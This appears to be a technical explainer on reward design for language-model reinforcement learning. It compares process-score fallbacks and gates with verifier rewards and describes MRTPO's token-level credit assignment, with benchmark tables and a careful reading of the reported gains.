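Summing step scores before normalizing them can favor long solutions. Suppose one failed solution has two steps that each score 0.9, and another has six that each score 0.4. Summed from the first step onward, the scores total 1.8 and 2.4. After normalization, the first step of the longer solution gets about +1.50 and the first step of the shorter one gets about +0.61, even though the longer solution's steps score lower.

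The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It includes results with the process scores multiplied into one number for the whole response and with the scores kept separate for each step.

| Process scores | Used for every group | Used only when all rollouts fail |
|---|---|---|
| One number per response | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| A score for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

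GRPO without process scores reached 24.8%. Compared with this baseline, both kinds of process score lowered the result when they replaced the verifier entirely and raised it when they replaced it only in certain cases. Restricting when the scores counted mattered more than how they were assigned to steps. Dr. GRPO, which also uses no process scores, reached 26.6%, so adding process scores gained about one point over the best simple method.

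The paper's summary reports improvements of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Those figures average the relative change on each benchmark, so small benchmarks can have a large effect on them. For example, at 7 billion parameters, solving one more of AIME's 30 problems counts as a 50% improvement. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger.

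The fallback also relies on the process model where it is least accurate. In *VeriGate*'s own checks, process scores separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on *DAPO*'s problems, where most groups would need the fallback. After training on especially hard prompts, *VeriGate*'s policy received a reasoning score of 0.14 from a second process model, compared with 0.03 for a policy trained on process scores alone. The two policies still got almost the same share of answers right, below 2%.

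The three ways of combining correctness with a process score affect different groups:

| When the process score changes the update | Weighted sum | Gate | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rollout is right | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some are right | Yes | Yes, among the right answers | No |
| Every rollout is wrong | Yes | No | Yes |

The choice therefore depends on what the process score is for. The fallback can't discourage right answers reached by luck, because it ignores the reasoning in any group that contains a right answer, and the gate can't help the policy learn from problems it can't yet solve. A designer could combine the two, since they never act on the same group. That would restore the process model's influence over every prompt, although the model could never make a wrong answer outrank a right one in the same group.

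### Sending each reward to the tokens it concerns

The original objection assumed one number per response, but an update needs one number per token, and tokens in the same response can get different numbers. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called MRTPO (Multi-Reward-to-Token Policy Optimization). Suppose a policy writes a database query in the right format, and the query runs but uses "at least 30" where it should use "more than 30". GDPO adds the format reward, the reward for running and the penalty for the wrong result, and gives every token the total. MRTPO puts most of the penalty on the faulty comparison and most of the format reward on the formatting tags.

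To find the tokens relevant to a reward, MRTPO feeds the finished response back through the policy with two different prompts. One adds the information each verifier uses, such as the required format, any error message from the database and the reference query. The other leaves out the information for that reward. At each position, the policy computes how likely each possible next token is under the two prompts, without generating new text. The tokens that depend most on the reward are those at the positions where these probabilities differ most.

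If q is this difference at token t for reward k, and q̄ is its average over the response, the token's share of the reward's advantage is

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\, \frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}.$$

Zhai and colleagues set β to 0.5. A token with four times the average relevance gets a weight of 2.5, and an irrelevant token gets 0.5. The weights average 1, so the response gets the same total as under GDPO.

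This can recover the signal from the earlier group where correctness and format canceled exactly. Its first rollout had +0.58 for correctness and −0.58 for format. A token in the answer with weights of 2.5 for correctness and 0.5 for format gets a total of +1.15. The weights could be reversed for the opening token, where the missing tag should have been, which gives −1.15. The response's total is still 0, but the update now encourages the answer and discourages the opening.

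The relevance scores are often highest on sensible tokens. When an instruction required the response to end with a certain phrase, that phrase made up about 4% of the tokens but received about 40% of the total relevance. When a response lacked required quotation marks, the relevance moved to the opening token.

Zhai and colleagues tested MRTPO on database queries, instructions with 5 to 13 constraints, and tool calls. The table shows average accuracy ± standard deviation over training runs. The tool-calling rows cover the "Live" part of the benchmark. MRTPO and GDPO differed less on the other part.

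| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, 3B | 65.4 ± 1.2 | 67.3 ± 1.7 | 68.6 ± 0.2 |
| Database queries, 7B | 70.9 ± 0.3 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 73.2 ± 0.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen3-4B | 61.1 ± 0.3 | 61.4 ± 0.8 | 62.5 ± 0.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 ± 0.6 | 56.7 ± 0.8 | 57.4 ± 0.6 |
| Tool calls, 1.5B | 64.8 ± 0.6 | 67.1 ± 2.4 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| Tool calls, 3B | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 68.9 ± 0.4 | 69.6 ± 0.7 |

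MRTPO has the highest average in every row, but its lead over GDPO is several times the variation between runs only for the 7-billion-parameter query model. In the other rows, the lead is about the size of that variation or not much larger. The table is also an independent test of GDPO, which beat GRPO in five of the six rows, mostly by small margins.

Zhai and colleagues argue that MRTPO helps more when a response has more rewards. They cite gains of 2.4 and 3.2 points on IFBench, an instruction benchmark whose constraints didn't appear in training. But the average gains across all the instruction benchmarks were 1.2 and 0.7 points, no larger than the gains of 1.3 and 1.6 points on database queries, which had only three rewards.

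An experiment with the 7-billion-parameter query model supports the idea that it matters which tokens get the credit. Shuffling the weights among the tokens lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO. Using one set of weights for all three rewards reached 72.6%. So about 1.0 of the 1.6-point gain over GDPO came from concentrating the total credit on relevant tokens, and 0.6 from giving each reward its own tokens.

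MRTPO sped up training most clearly on the tool-calling format, which depends on a few tags. After 10 steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the required format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO, 2% with GDPO and 4% with GRPO. Each training step takes 10% to 20% longer with MRTPO because it requires extra passes through the model.

MRTPO needs a verifier whose information fits into a prompt, so it can't assign a length reward to particular tokens, because that reward depends on the whole response. It also depends on the verifier's information being correct. If the reference query is wrong, a correct query will differ from it at exactly the tokens that make the correct query right, and those tokens may then get the largest share of an undeserved penalty.
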